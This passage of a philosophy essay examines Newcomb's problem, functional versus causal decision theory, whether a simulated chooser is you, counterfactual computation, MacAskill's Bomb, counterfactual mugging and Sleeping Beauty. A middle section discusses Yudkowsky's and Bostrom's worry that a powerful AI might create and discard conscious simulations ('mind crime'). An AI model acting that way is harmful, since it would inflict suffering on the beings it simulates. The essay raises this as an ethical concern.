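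His second version, which is harder to answer, makes the physical process more complicated, one small step at a time, until it is a full predictor that reasons about you. At some step, a tiny physical change must change the answer from "take both" to "take one".

One reply is that any theory of expected value has tipping points. Suppose a biased coin determines whether the predictor fills the box before you choose or waits to see what you do. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes until the chance of waiting passes one in a thousand, and taking one box after that. This isn't alarming, because the two choices are worth the same at the tipping point. A similar reply can work for FDT if you are unsure whether the prediction depends on your procedure. As the predictor becomes more sophisticated, your probability that the prediction depends on your procedure rises gradually, and FDT's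 advice changes when that probability passes about one in a thousand.

This reply covers an uncertain chooser, but MacAskill can describe one who knows exactly how the predictor works. For that chooser, if dependence on the chooser's procedure is all or nothing, the advantage of one-boxing would jump from −$1,000 to nearly $1,000,000 in a single small step. To avoid the jump, FDT needs dependence to come in degrees, and nobody has worked out how to measure them.

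The pragmatic version of FDT accepts the change and places it where your way of choosing starts to make a usable difference to the prediction. You take both boxes if the predictor goes by nationality, because how you choose makes no such difference, and one box if the predictor simulates you, because then it does. Its author also considers an intermediate case, a perceptive person with a good gut sense of who will take one box, and thinks you should usually take both. That seems too hasty, since with a million dollars at stake, even a slim chance that the person's hunch responds to how you reason would justify giving up $1,000.

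### Where Neal's own advice changes

Neal recommends taking both boxes when the predictor sorts people and one when it simulates them, so he too needs a boundary between sorting and simulating. Statistics can get very detailed. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million categories, too many to sample one by one, but a statistical model that considers the facts and the choice only in pairs needs just 231 numbers. Such statistics stop helping only when the facts are so detailed that they fit only you.

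Neal says in a footnote, without arguing for it, that if an exact simulation of you had no conscious experience, he would treat it like prediction by category. His advice therefore depends on whether you could be the predictor's model, and MacAskill could ask him how a tiny improvement to a computer model can change the number of boxes you should take.

Neal can give much the same answer as the defenders of FDT. As the model becomes more like a person, the probability that you are the model rises, and causal decision theory switches to taking one box when that probability passes 1 in 1,001. He also finds it hard to imagine a simulation that is convincing from the inside but only about 70% accurate, which would make borderline cases rare. This is in tension with his view that even a good simulation of some people would often choose differently from them, because such a simulation could be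 fully conscious and still predict badly.

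## A model with no experience: is the simulated chooser you?

Suppose the predictor's model always gives the same answer as you but feels nothing. Neal would take both boxes, as he would if the predictor went by birthplace. Others would take one, because they think the model is still you in the way that matters. "The simulation is you" can mean any of three things:

- **Same answer:** the model gives the same answer as you to this problem.
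- **Viewpoint:** the model has experiences, and nothing in your own experience tells you that you aren't the model.
- **Same person:** you and the model are one person, as you and the child in your old school photographs are.

### What each claim requires

Giving the same answer as you requires very little. A participant in one online argument pointed out that an accurate model of you could have the opposite goals, provided that it always chose the worst option by those goals. Someone replied that this is a perverse way to describe an agent that shares your goals. That seems fair, but a slip of paper can have the right answer written on it without having any goals.

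You might be the simulated chooser only if its experience is enough like yours that you could mistake it for your own. A dog in the deliberation room would have a viewpoint, but you can tell that you aren't the dog. For a functionalist, a model has your kind of experience if its internal states are organised as yours are, so predicting your choice correctly isn't enough. A correct prediction isn't necessary either, because a simulation could feel exactly like you until a stray memory led it to choose differently.

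Being the same person is harder to define. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a machine that scans you on Earth and builds a replica of you on Mars. The scan damages your heart, leaving you a few days to live. The replica isn't you, since the two of you could talk on the phone. Parfit, a philosopher, argues that this is still almost as good as ordinary survival, because someone with your memories, character and plans will live on. In his view, this psychological continuity is what matters, even when it doesn't make two people the same person.

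| | Same answer | Viewpoint you could mistake for yours | Same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip of paper with your choice on it | Yes | No | No |
| A perfect model that feels nothing | Yes | No | No, on most views |
| A conscious simulation that is easily distracted | Not always | Yes | Disputed |
| You at eighteen | Perhaps not | No | Yes |

A simulated chooser is in much the same position as the dying person on Earth. The predictor will soon switch off the simulation, and someone with nearly the same memories and plans will leave with the money. If you accepted Parfit's view and were the simulation, you would care about that person's winnings almost as much as your own. This is an answer to egoists who care only about their own later selves, because Parfit denies that such concern depends on strict identity.

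The arguments for one-boxing rest on different claims about the model. Evidential decision theory requires only a good chance that the model gives your answer. Functional decision theory (FDT) also requires the answers to match because both depend on your decision procedure, so a slip of paper that happens to show your answer doesn't count. The causal argument requires the simulation to have a viewpoint. In *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a rational agent should have "significant credence" in being the simulation, which makes no sense if the simulation has no experience. The causal argument also requires the simulated chooser to care about the real one, but they don't have to be the same person. Neal denies that they are, and his case of three simulations supports him.

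If the model feels nothing, then, the evidential and functional arguments still work, but the causal one fails.

### "I am conscious, so I am not the model"

A causal theorist could use this to justify two-boxing:

1. The predictor's model has no experiences.
2. I am having experiences now.
3. So I am not the model, and the predictor has already filled the boxes or left the opaque one empty.
4. So I should take both.

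Neal accepts this reasoning if simulations feel nothing. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that acts like a person but has no experience. You know you aren't a zombie, so you know you aren't a zombie simulation.

It is hard to be sure that the model feels nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that, in the actual world, anything organised like a conscious brain is conscious. He thinks we can conceive of zombies, but he does not think a predictor could build one. According to *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, he argues that even a superintelligent being who knew the position of every particle would need to be told, as an additional fact, that people have experiences.

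A causal decision theorist would have to be more than 99.8% sure that the simulation isn't conscious before taking both boxes, and few claims about consciousness deserve that much confidence. Let f be your probability that the simulation is conscious, and suppose that, if it is, you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser. Your probability of being the simulation is then f/2. If a simulated you would care about the real one, causal decision theory recommends taking one box when f/2 > 1/1,001, or when f is above about 0.002.

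If you take both boxes because you think "I am conscious, so I am not the model", an accurate model has to reproduce that thought's effect on your choice, even if the thought is true. A detailed model would produce the same words and then take both boxes. The predictor would leave the opaque box empty, and you would get $1,000. A chooser who was not swayed by the thought and took only the opaque box would get $1,000,000.

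So you can't use your consciousness to outwit the predictor. A clock that runs backwards only in the simulation could lead you to choose differently there, but a lack of experience can't, because by assumption it doesn't affect what the model does.

None of this refutes the conclusion that you aren't the model, which is true when you think it even though the same words are false when the model produces them. You couldn't tell which case you are in from the words alone, since the same process produces them in both. But a believer in zombies will say that you also have the experience itself, which the model lacks. A causal theorist who accepts this can admit that they will probably leave with $1,000 and still think it rational to take both boxes.

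The reply also doesn't show that an accurate model has to resemble a mind. If you would take both boxes anyway, the model can leave out the thought. If the thought does decide your choice, the model may need only one line to account for it: "Will conclude that it is conscious and take both."

You could also keep the belief that you are real and ignore it when you choose. Everyone who consciously thinks "I exist" is right, and it usually does no harm if an unconscious model reaches the same conclusion. Newcomb's problem is an exception, because the model's conclusion affects what goes into the box. A follower of FDT can therefore be certain of being real and still take one box. A causal theorist can't ignore the belief, because for them the right choice depends on whether they are real.

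### A simulation that never runs

A functionalist could also be sure of not being the simulation if the computer never ran it. In 2019 the physicist Adam Brown gave a talk about this possibility, known as counterfactual computation. Musser (2019) writes in *Schrödinger's Zombie* that computers in physics laboratories have already produced answers without running.

The idea comes from a thought experiment about testing a bomb. A live bomb explodes if a single particle of light, a photon, touches its trigger, but a dud lets the photon pass. You send a photon into a device with two paths, arranged so that the photon always leaves by exit A if both paths are clear. Then you put the bomb on one path. A dud changes nothing, but a live bomb disturbs the interference between the paths, so the photon sometimes leaves by exit B. If it does, you know the bomb is live even though it hasn't exploded.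 In the simplest version, a live bomb explodes half the time, and the photon leaves by exit B a quarter of the time. In the remaining quarter, the photon leaves by exit A and you can't tell whether the bomb is live.

If you replace the bomb with a computer that runs only when the photon reaches it, you can sometimes learn the result of a computation that didn't take place. Stuart (2021) reports in *Outside the Box* that Patrick Hayden and his doctoral student Noah Shutty at Stanford applied this to Newcomb's problem. They suggest that a predictor could learn what the simulation would choose without creating a conscious copy of the chooser. You would then know that you were real, and a causal theorist would go back to taking both boxes.

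Physicists disagree about the method's limits. It can identify a live bomb without touching it, but not a dud. Vaidman, in *The Impossibility of the Counterfactual Computation for all Possible Outcomes*, argues that one proposed device similarly can't produce every possible answer without running. If this is true of any such device, a predictor might be able to learn that you will take both boxes without running a simulation, but it would have to run the simulation to learn that you will take only one. Hosten, in *Counterfactual computation revisited*, defends a related method against a similar criticism. He concedes that the critics are right under the existing definition of counterfactual computation, but he thinks this definition misdescribes the physics and proposes another. The disagreement is therefore partly about what it means for a computer not to run, and functionalism offers little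 help when a computer is in a quantum superposition of running and not running.

### Does every good prediction contain you?

Two decision theorists debated online whether a theory of how predictions depend on your choice would also tell you which beings you might be. One of them, a sceptic, thought a perfect predictor might work from high-level facts about you without ever creating a conscious being. The sceptic therefore thought "you might be in a simulation" was best understood as a useful pretence.

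The other was drawn to the much bolder view that any equally good means of predicting you is equally an instance of you, and equally conscious, whether it simulates your neurons or reasons logically about what you would do. This view is attractive mainly for its simplicity, because we may not need two separate ideas if "could I be this?" and "does this depend on my choice?" always have the same bearing on a decision. The sceptic preferred a theory that works with any answer to which beings are conscious, so that people who disagree about consciousness can still agree about how to choose.

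The sceptic's counterexample was a box that only outputs the word "true". If a reliable source tells you that the box will give the same answer as you, its output is linked to yours as far as you know. Someone with a completely different problem could be linked to the same box. On the bold view, the box would then have two people's experiences at once.

Its defender then made a weaker claim, that anything linked to you in this way must have you somewhere in its computation or its past. A transcript of a conversation isn't conscious, but it exists because you spoke. Whoever picked a box to match your answer must have worked out your answer first. The sceptic then supposed that you can't see how the predictor works, and know only that a reliable tester has found it accurate. The defender gave an example in which the predictor tells you that the way you are about to turn your head corresponds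 exactly to the orbit of a certain asteroid. The defender admitted that this case was difficult, but suggested that the predictor had first predicted your movement and then looked for an asteroid to fit it.

The weaker claim is plausible, but it doesn't give the causal theorist a reason to take one box. If a predictor watched you play a similar game yesterday, you are part of its past, but you don't have to wonder whether you are yesterday's player. The bold claim would give that reason, but it wrongly makes consciousness depend on a link to you. You can become linked to a box just by learning something about it, and that can't give the box experiences.

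### From copied neurons to a proof

Another argument for counting all accurate models of you as you relies on a series of small changes. It starts with a neuron-by-neuron copy of your brain. Tiny machines that do the same jobs replace the neurons, and software versions then replace the machines. Next, formulas that give the same results replace groups of simulated neurons, and theorems replace groups of formulas, until only a proof that you take one box is left. The answer never changes, and no step seems large enough to turn you into something else. The argument's proposer concluded that decision theory can't have separate rules for you and for simulations of you, because there is no sharp line between them.

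A causal theorist doesn't need a sharp line between models that are minds and models that aren't. The two can differ without one, as day and night do, and the probability the theorist assigns to being the model can fall gradually as the model becomes less like a mind.

In the early steps, each machine does the same job as the neuron it replaced, so the copy keeps the organisation that functionalists care about. The formulas and theorems in the later steps preserve only the results. Someone who works through a program line by line and writes down what each line would do has run the program, even if they call it a proof. A proof that followed every simulated neuron in this way might therefore be a very slow simulation, but a proof that shows only that you are a committed one-boxer is nothing like a simulation.

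Functionalists have more trouble with a model cut down for a single deliberation. Suppose a million of its simulated neurons never fire while it thinks about the boxes. Deleting them in advance changes nothing that happens in the model, but the model can now respond to fewer situations. For example, it might not react if a fire alarm rang. If experience depends only on what happens, the deletion doesn't affect it, but you may then have to accept that a recording of the neurons' activity could be conscious too. If experience also depends on what the model could have done, deleting neurons that never fired might change or end it.

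In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time you type something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as yours and prints the next line. Block says the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, even though it can converse as well as a person.

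A lookup table for Newcomb's problem would list every sequence of events that might happen to you in the deliberation room, with your choice in each case. If one yes-or-no event happened every second for ten minutes, the table would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. It would predict your choice perfectly, but a functionalist would say it has no viewpoint, because looking up an entry is nothing like your deliberation. So a model can give your answer in every possible situation without being someone you could be.

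Someone would still have to fill in the table. If the predictor did this by simulating you once for each entry, each simulation would be conscious on a functionalist view. Even if you knew you weren't the table, you might still be one of the simulations used to fill it. If nothing unexpected can happen in the room, the table needs only one entry and is hardly more complicated than the box that always outputs "true".

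### Someone who can be harmed

If accurate prediction creates a conscious being, the predictor can harm that being. In his 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky worried that a powerful AI trying to understand people would look for the most accurate models of them, and that some of those models would themselves be people. If the AI tested and discarded thousands of models, it might create and kill thousands of people.

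Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that a model passes only if it definitely isn't a person. Such a test is easier to design than a full definition of a person because it can reject every doubtful case, even if that means rejecting many harmless models. It would pass a table of birthplaces but reject a neuron-by-neuron copy of you.

Nick Bostrom called this kind of harm "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines a superintelligent machine that creates vast numbers of conscious simulations to study human psychology, exposes them to different conditions, and destroys them when they are no longer useful.

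The predictor in Newcomb's problem does something similar on a small scale. It simulates a chooser who spends a few anxious minutes thinking about money, then switches the simulation off. On Parfit's view this may not be much of a loss, since someone very similar goes on living. A predictor that used full simulation to find out whether you would give up a secret under torture would do more harm, because it would have to torture the simulation.

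Hayden's work raises the same concern about planning a life. People might one day simulate their choices to see which would lead to a satisfying life, but Stuart points out that a conscious copy might have to live through the bad outcomes. Comparing a hundred plans over forty years each would mean 4,000 years of experience, much of it perhaps miserable. Hayden is investigating whether counterfactual computation could reveal how the plans turn out without creating anyone to live through them.

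If a simulation were in pain, it would matter how many beings were suffering, and that may also be hard to say. In discussing AI participants, Neal considers a computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors. He asks whether it would produce one conscious being or two, and whether the answer matters for anything.

Simulating less of the mind avoids the problem when the choice depends on little of it. If you take one box because of a simple rule about payoffs, the predictor can apply the rule without creating anyone who worries about the money. Pain is harder to leave out, because whether you would give up the secret under torture may depend on how much it hurts. The predictor might then have to simulate the part of your mind that suffers.

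A predictor that avoids creating anyone also removes a causal theorist's reason to take one box. If it announces that it uses only models that pass Yudkowsky's test, every chooser who trusts it knows they are not a simulation. The causal theorist then takes both boxes and, if the model is accurate, gets $1,000.

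## Boxes the chooser can see into: what the simulated chooser is shown

A predictor that runs your decision procedure in advance must give it a description of the problem, and parts of that description may be false. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has to mislead the simulated chooser about whether the boxes have already been filled. *Omega lies* points out that the problem also describes the predictor as completely trustworthy.

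The falsehood matters little when the opaque box is shut, because the real and simulated choosers hear the same words and see the same things. It matters more when the chooser can see the money, the result of a coin toss, or a bomb. The predictor must then decide what to show the simulation, and what a chooser sees may be evidence about whether it is the simulation.

### Announcements that are true in both places

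One participant in the thread suggested that the predictor could tell the chooser that either it is simulating them to learn their response, or this is reality and it has already predicted their response. This statement is true whether the chooser is simulated or real, and the participant thought it left the problem essentially the same.

Others disagreed, because the announcement might change what the chooser wants. Someone who learns that they have an even chance of being switched off after answering may care more about delaying the answer than about the money. Another participant argued that if you value simulated money as much as real money, causal decision theory again recommends taking both boxes. That holds only if you ignore what the real chooser gets, because taking one box in the simulation gives up $1,000 of simulated money but puts $1,000,000 in a real box. The simplest remedy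 in the thread is to stipulate that the simulated chooser receives nothing.

A predictor that doesn't simulate you deceives nobody. It still has to work out how you would respond to a false statement you believed, but supposing that you believe a falsehood isn't lying to you.

You could also remove the falsehood by using a fallible predictor with separate published accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers. One participant asked whether this problem would become the original as both accuracies approached 100%, which would make the falsehood irrelevant. It would under evidential decision theory, but under causal decision theory the answer also depends on whether the predictor runs a simulation.

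### A million dollars in plain sight

If both boxes are transparent, you can see whether the million is there, so taking one box gives you no more evidence about it. Evidential decision theory then recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does. Functional decision theory (FDT) still recommends taking one, as Soares explains in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange of letters published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Schwarz uses this case against FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*, since someone who sees the million and takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who would do this almost never see the million.

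The predictor's task is now harder because your choice may depend on what you see, and what you see depends on the prediction. You could follow any of four rules, and for two of them there is no single correct prediction. The last column assumes that the predictor shows the simulation a full box and fills the real one only if the simulation takes that box alone.

| Your rule | Forecasts that would come true | What you receive |
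|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever you see | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Take both whatever you see | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Take one if the million is there, both if it isn't | Either | $1,000,000 |
| Take both if the million is there, one if it isn't | Neither | $0 |

Someone who follows the last rule falsifies any forecast they can see. If the predictor fills the box, they take both boxes, and if it leaves the box empty, they take only that one. The predictor can avoid this difficulty by always showing the simulation a full box, because it then only has to find out what the person would do if they saw a million dollars. The simulation takes both boxes, so the real person sees an empty box, takes only that one and leaves with nothing. They have acted against the forecast, but the predictor was right about what they would do if they saw the million.

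With this method, the simulated full box gives a false picture of the real one only to people who would take both. In the MIRI exchange, Soares makes the more general point that a predictor doesn't know beforehand which situations can really arise, so it may have to imagine you in some that can't. His example is a blackmail letter. Your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether it does, and sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true:

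- you have no termites and will pay
- you have termites and won't pay

If you would refuse to pay, you get the letter only when you have termites. To learn that you would refuse, the predictor must imagine you getting the letter in a house without termites and refusing, which never happens. That imagined refusal is why no letter comes when the house has no termites. Soares sums up the idea by saying that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". If the chance of termites is 10%, people who refuse lose $100,000 on average and people who pay lose $100,900.

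If the predictor in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem runs a conscious simulation of you, it always shows the simulation a full box, so seeing the million doesn't prove that you are real. If you are set on taking both boxes, an accurate predictor will leave your real box empty, so if you see a full one, you are almost certainly the simulation. If you are set on taking one box, both the real and simulated choosers see a full box, and you might be either. If you care about the real chooser, causal decision theory recommends taking one box once your probability of being the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001, and in both cases it is far higher than that. If you see an empty box, you must be real, so you should take both boxes and keep the $1,000.

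### The coin that landed tails

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a predictor that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, provided it predicts you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks you for the $100. You didn't know about the game before the toss and will never meet the predictor again.

Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth:

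½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

After the predictor tells you how the coin landed, paying seems only to cost you $100. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the probabilities of one half in this calculation come from. They were right until you learned the result. Someone who still uses them is following the rule they would have chosen earlier, not acting on what they now believe.

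A simulation can give you a reason to pay even after you hear that the coin landed tails. Suppose the predictor simulates you only if the coin lands heads, to find out whether you would have paid. It has to tell the simulated chooser that the coin landed tails, so when you hear this, you could be the real chooser after tails or the simulated one after heads. Paying costs you $100 if you are real, and causes the real you to receive $10,000 if you are simulated. If you give each possibility equal credence, causal decision theory gives paying an expected advantage of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. This is the same calculation as Nesov's, except that each ½ is now your credence about which chooser you are.

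*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes this argument with a prize of $1,000,000. It again assumes that the simulated chooser cares about the real one, and also that the predictor makes a prediction only when the coin lands heads. The argument can work without the second assumption. If the predictor runs a simulation whether the coin lands heads or tails, three possible choosers hear "tails", and the one simulated after tails affects nothing by paying. Giving each a probability of one third makes paying worth $3,300. In the original version, you should pay whenever your probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 101.

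The predictor's honesty is a more awkward assumption. Nesov stipulates that the predictor is absolutely honest, with "no word-twisting". If you believe that the coin landed tails, you can't be a simulation run after heads, so under causal decision theory you should keep your $100. A participant in *Omega lies* defended the predictor by saying that it is talking about the simulated coin, which did land tails. But if "the coin" can mean a simulated one, you can no longer infer from the announcement that you are real. The causal argument for paying therefore works only if you don't take the predictor's words at face value. The predictor could avoid the problem by saying that either the coin landed tails or the predictor is simulating what you would do if it had.

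Some people would pay without thinking about simulations. One commenter on Nesov's post imagines a $10,000 draw with two tickets left, one of them the winner. Your friend Bob buys one for you for $100 while you are out. It loses, and he asks for his money back. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, so repaying him seems fair. But you also want Bob to do you favours like this again, and he might have handed over the winnings without asking whether you would have paid for a losing ticket.

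Another commenter imagined a predictor that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Nesov's. If p is the probability that you will meet this predictor instead of Nesov's, being someone who pays is better only when (1 − p) × $4,950 is more than p × $10,000, which means p must be below about 0.33. The example is a fair warning against adopting a rule for one imaginary predictor while ignoring others. But it matters little once you have met Nesov's predictor and have no reason to expect the other one.

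### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case with higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to predict which box you would take. She put the bomb in Left only if she predicted Right, and she left a note saying that she had done so. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will reward or punish you for the kind of person you are.

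| | She predicted Right | She predicted Left |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | You burn to death | You lose nothing |
| Take Right | You lose $100 | You lose $100 |

Causal and evidential decision theory recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if your procedure chose Left, the simulation would almost certainly have chosen it too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks this disqualifies FDT. He holds that when you know what situation you are in and what each act will bring, you should take the act with the best result, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs.

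Defenders of FDT reply that you should judge the choice by the odds before the prediction. Someone committed to Left then has one chance in 10²⁴ of dying, and someone committed to Right pays $100. Left is the better commitment unless you value your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* points out that people who take Left almost never see the bomb. Abram Demski, a decision theorist who commented on MacAskill's draft, compares the objection to a gambler complaining about a sensible bet after losing it. But unlike the gambler, who can't withdraw the bet once the dice have fallen, you can still avoid the bomb by paying $100.

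Another commenter suspected that the example is persuasive because of how people react to tiny chances of horrible deaths. Few people would press a button that paid $100 and had one chance in a trillion trillion of burning them alive, although they take larger risks for less every day. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making errors more common. FDT would still recommend paying $1,000 to avoid paying $100, so MacAskill's objection would remain.

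### Whoever sees the bomb may be the simulation

Another reply is that you don't know what situation you are in. The predictor had to find out what you would do after reading a note that she had predicted Right. If she did this by showing a simulation of you the note and the bomb, you might be the simulation. One commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* concluded that you almost certainly are, and should take Left.

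This conclusion depends on which box you already intend to take. If you would take Left, your simulation always sees the bomb, but the real you sees it only if the predictor errs, so you can be almost certain that you are the simulation. Taking Left then harms no one and keeps the bomb out of the real box. If you would take Right, the real and simulated choosers both see the bomb, so you have about an even chance of being real. Suppose you value your life at $10,000,000. Taking Left would save the real chooser $100 if you are simulated but cost nearly $10,000,000 if you are real, so causal decision theory recommends Right.

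A causal theorist therefore has reason to take whichever box they expect to take, Left or Right. This doesn't happen in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, because the simulated chooser's decision is worth a million dollars and the real one's only a thousand. In Bomb, the real chooser has far more at stake. The possibility of being simulated shows that taking Left can be reasonable, but not that someone who intends to take Right is making a mistake.

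It also doesn't help someone who wouldn't care about the real chooser if they were a simulation. They will choose as if they were real and take Right. One commenter argued that even this egoist would want to commit to Left before seeing the boxes. Another replied that an egoist who hasn't made that commitment is still rational to take Right.

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If the predictor showed it an empty Left box, it took Left, as anyone would. A real chooser who then finds a bomb in Left knows that the predictor made its one error in a trillion trillion, and even under FDT the chooser should pay the $100. FDT conflicts with MacAskill's view only if the predictor showed the simulation a bomb, or at least considered how the chooser would respond to one.

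### A predictor who runs nothing

The predictor might instead have worked out your choice from your decision procedure, without running a conscious model. In that case, anyone who sees the bomb is real and will burn if they take Left. The commenter who recommended Left to a probable simulation recommends Right here, and compares the case to Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him once you arrive. Seeing the bomb when nobody has simulated you is like waking up after the driver has decided to rescue you.

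FDT still recommends Left if MacAskill removes the simulation from the example, because the predictor's reasoning still depended on your procedure. So "you are probably the simulation" can't be FDT's full defence.

Soares's account of imaginary situations doesn't require a simulation, since the predictor has to consider what you would do in front of a bomb even if she only reasons about it. The account explains why someone might want to be a person who takes Left. It is less reassuring to someone looking at the bomb, because nobody sees anything in a situation that the predictor merely imagined.

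A chooser in real life would also have reason to doubt the story. Suppose you are settled on Left, know that nobody simulated you, and initially thought there was a one-in-a-trillion chance that the predictor was a fraud who always plants a bomb. An honest predictor would leave you a bomb only once in a trillion trillion times, so after seeing one you should think fraud about a trillion times more likely than an honest mistake. MacAskill rules out this doubt by stipulating the error rate, but it may help explain why taking Left seems so foolish.

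### Splitting the problem by whether the predictor is right

Soares's method of splitting a problem by whether the predictor predicts you correctly also works when the predictor runs no simulation. He applies it to Parfit's hitchhiker, at the point where you are standing at a cash machine in the city and could leave without paying.

If the driver misread you, everyone agrees that you should keep the money. If he read you correctly, you can't both be in the city and leave without paying, because he would have left you in the desert. Supposing that you don't pay therefore contradicts what you see, and you need a way to decide what would happen instead. A causal theorist supposes that you would still be in the city with your money, while Soares supposes that you would have died in the desert, so he pays.

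In the MIRI exchange, he defends this way of reasoning with a choice between $1 and $100. You are told that you will take the $100 only if a cosmic ray has struck your brain, which would mean a $1,000 hospital bill. Evidential decision theory recommends the $1, since taking the $100 would be a sign that you had lost $900 overall. Followers of causal decision theory and FDT take the $100, which shows that what they were told was false. So a problem's description can include a claim about your choice that you can falsify, and a good theory shouldn't simply accept it.

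Carlsmith suggested resisting the argument at the cash machine on the grounds that if you leave without paying, you show that the driver misread you, and in that case keeping the money was the right choice. Soares answers that this treats the driver's accuracy as something you control. Evidential decision theory works much as Carlsmith suggests, because it lets the probability that the driver misread you depend on what you do. Soares's method requires combining the two cases using the same probabilities whether or not you pay.

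Applied to Bomb, the method gives almost all the weight to the case where the predictor read you correctly, and a causal theorist has to recommend Right even there. But dividing the problem into cases doesn't show what would have happened in that case if you had taken Left. The causal theorist supposes that the bomb would still be there and the predictor would have been wrong, while a follower of FDT supposes that the predictor would still be right and the box would have been empty.

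Carlsmith wondered whether it is worse to be wrong about what would happen than to have strange views about what is rational. Soares accepts that being wrong about what would happen would be a valid objection to his position, but he thinks the causal theorist makes that mistake. When the box is opaque, Soares's way of supposing things requires you to revise only a guess about what is inside, but in the bomb case you have to suppose that something you can see isn't there.

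## A predictor that is right three times in four: how likely are you to be the simulation?

If a predictor is certain to simulate you once, you can split your credence evenly between being the real chooser and the simulated one. A less accurate predictor might simulate only some people, or nobody. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal theorist could treat every predictor as if it ran simulations, and whether this would always allow the ex ante optimal policy.

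They start with a predictor that is right 75% of the time. Suppose it tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it ignores you and fills the opaque box with probability one half. If the coin lands tails, it simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Someone who takes one box then finds the million with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, and someone who takes both finds it with probability 0.25. Before the problem begins, the two policies are worth:

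- one-boxing: 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000
- two-boxing: 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000

One-boxing is better by $499,000. A causal theorist already facing the boxes needs to know how likely they are to be the simulation, which depends on how the coin landed.

### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers have argued about a problem with the same structure since Adam Elga published a paper on it in 2000. Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

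Halfers answer one half, reasoning that Beauty knew she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so she learns nothing new by waking. Thirders answer one third because in 1,000 runs of the experiment she would wake about 1,500 times, and only about 500 of those awakenings would follow heads.

In the 75% case, there is one chooser after heads and there are two after tails. A halfer gives tails a probability of one half and divides it evenly between the real and simulated choosers, so the probability of being the simulation is ¼. A thirder gives a probability of ⅓ to each of the three positions: real after heads, real after tails, and simulated after tails. If the simulated chooser would care about the real one, the causal advantage of one-boxing is:

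- with halfing: ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $1,000 = $249,250
- with thirding: ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

Both figures favour one box, and both are below $499,000. The thirder's figure is lower because it is an average per chooser. The simulated chooser appears half the time and the real one always does, so the expected number of choosers is 1.5, and multiplying $332,667 by 1.5 gives $499,000. This works because a thirder's credence in each position is proportional to how often that position is expected to occur. The total is therefore ½ × $1,000,000 − 1 × $1,000.

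Halfing can lead a causal theorist to the wrong policy when the large prize is smaller. With a prize of $2,500, one-boxers average $1,875 and two-boxers $1,625. A causal thirder expects to gain about $167 by taking one box instead of both, but a causal halfer expects to lose $125 that way and takes both.

Evidential decision theory works better with halfing. It already accounts for the simulation's matching choice when you are the real chooser, so an evidential thirder overweights the case where there is a simulation. One-boxing is the best policy to choose in advance when the large prize is more than $2,000. The table shows how large the prize must be before each combination recommends one-boxing.

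| | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | More than $3,000 | More than $2,000 |
| Evidential decision theory | More than $2,000 | More than $1,500 |

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study the two successful combinations. They use a version called double halfing, in which Beauty still gives heads a probability of one half after learning that it is Monday.

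Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes a common way to test halfing and thirding by attaching decisions to the problem and seeing whether each belief leads to reasonable choices. The table suggests that this test can't settle the dispute alone, because a causal theorist would conclude that thirders are right and an evidential theorist would conclude that halfers are.

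The causal thirder agrees with evidential decision theory at other levels of accuracy too. If the predictor simulates you with probability r and otherwise guesses at random, it is right with probability (1 + r)/2. With the usual prizes, a causal thirder takes one box when r × 1,000,000 > 1,000, so r must be above 0.001 and the accuracy above 0.5005. Evidential decision theory gives the same threshold.

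A predictor could also reach 75% accuracy by always simulating you but ignoring the result half the time. You would then have an even chance of being the simulation, and one-boxing would have a causal advantage of ½ × ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $249,500. There are now two choosers, so the total advantage is again $499,000. How the predictor makes its mistakes therefore affects a thirder's credence in being the simulation, but not the thirder's choice. It can affect a halfer's choice. With the $2,500 prize, a causal halfer takes both boxes if the predictor sometimes skips the simulation and one box if it sometimes ignores the result.

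### The absent-minded driver

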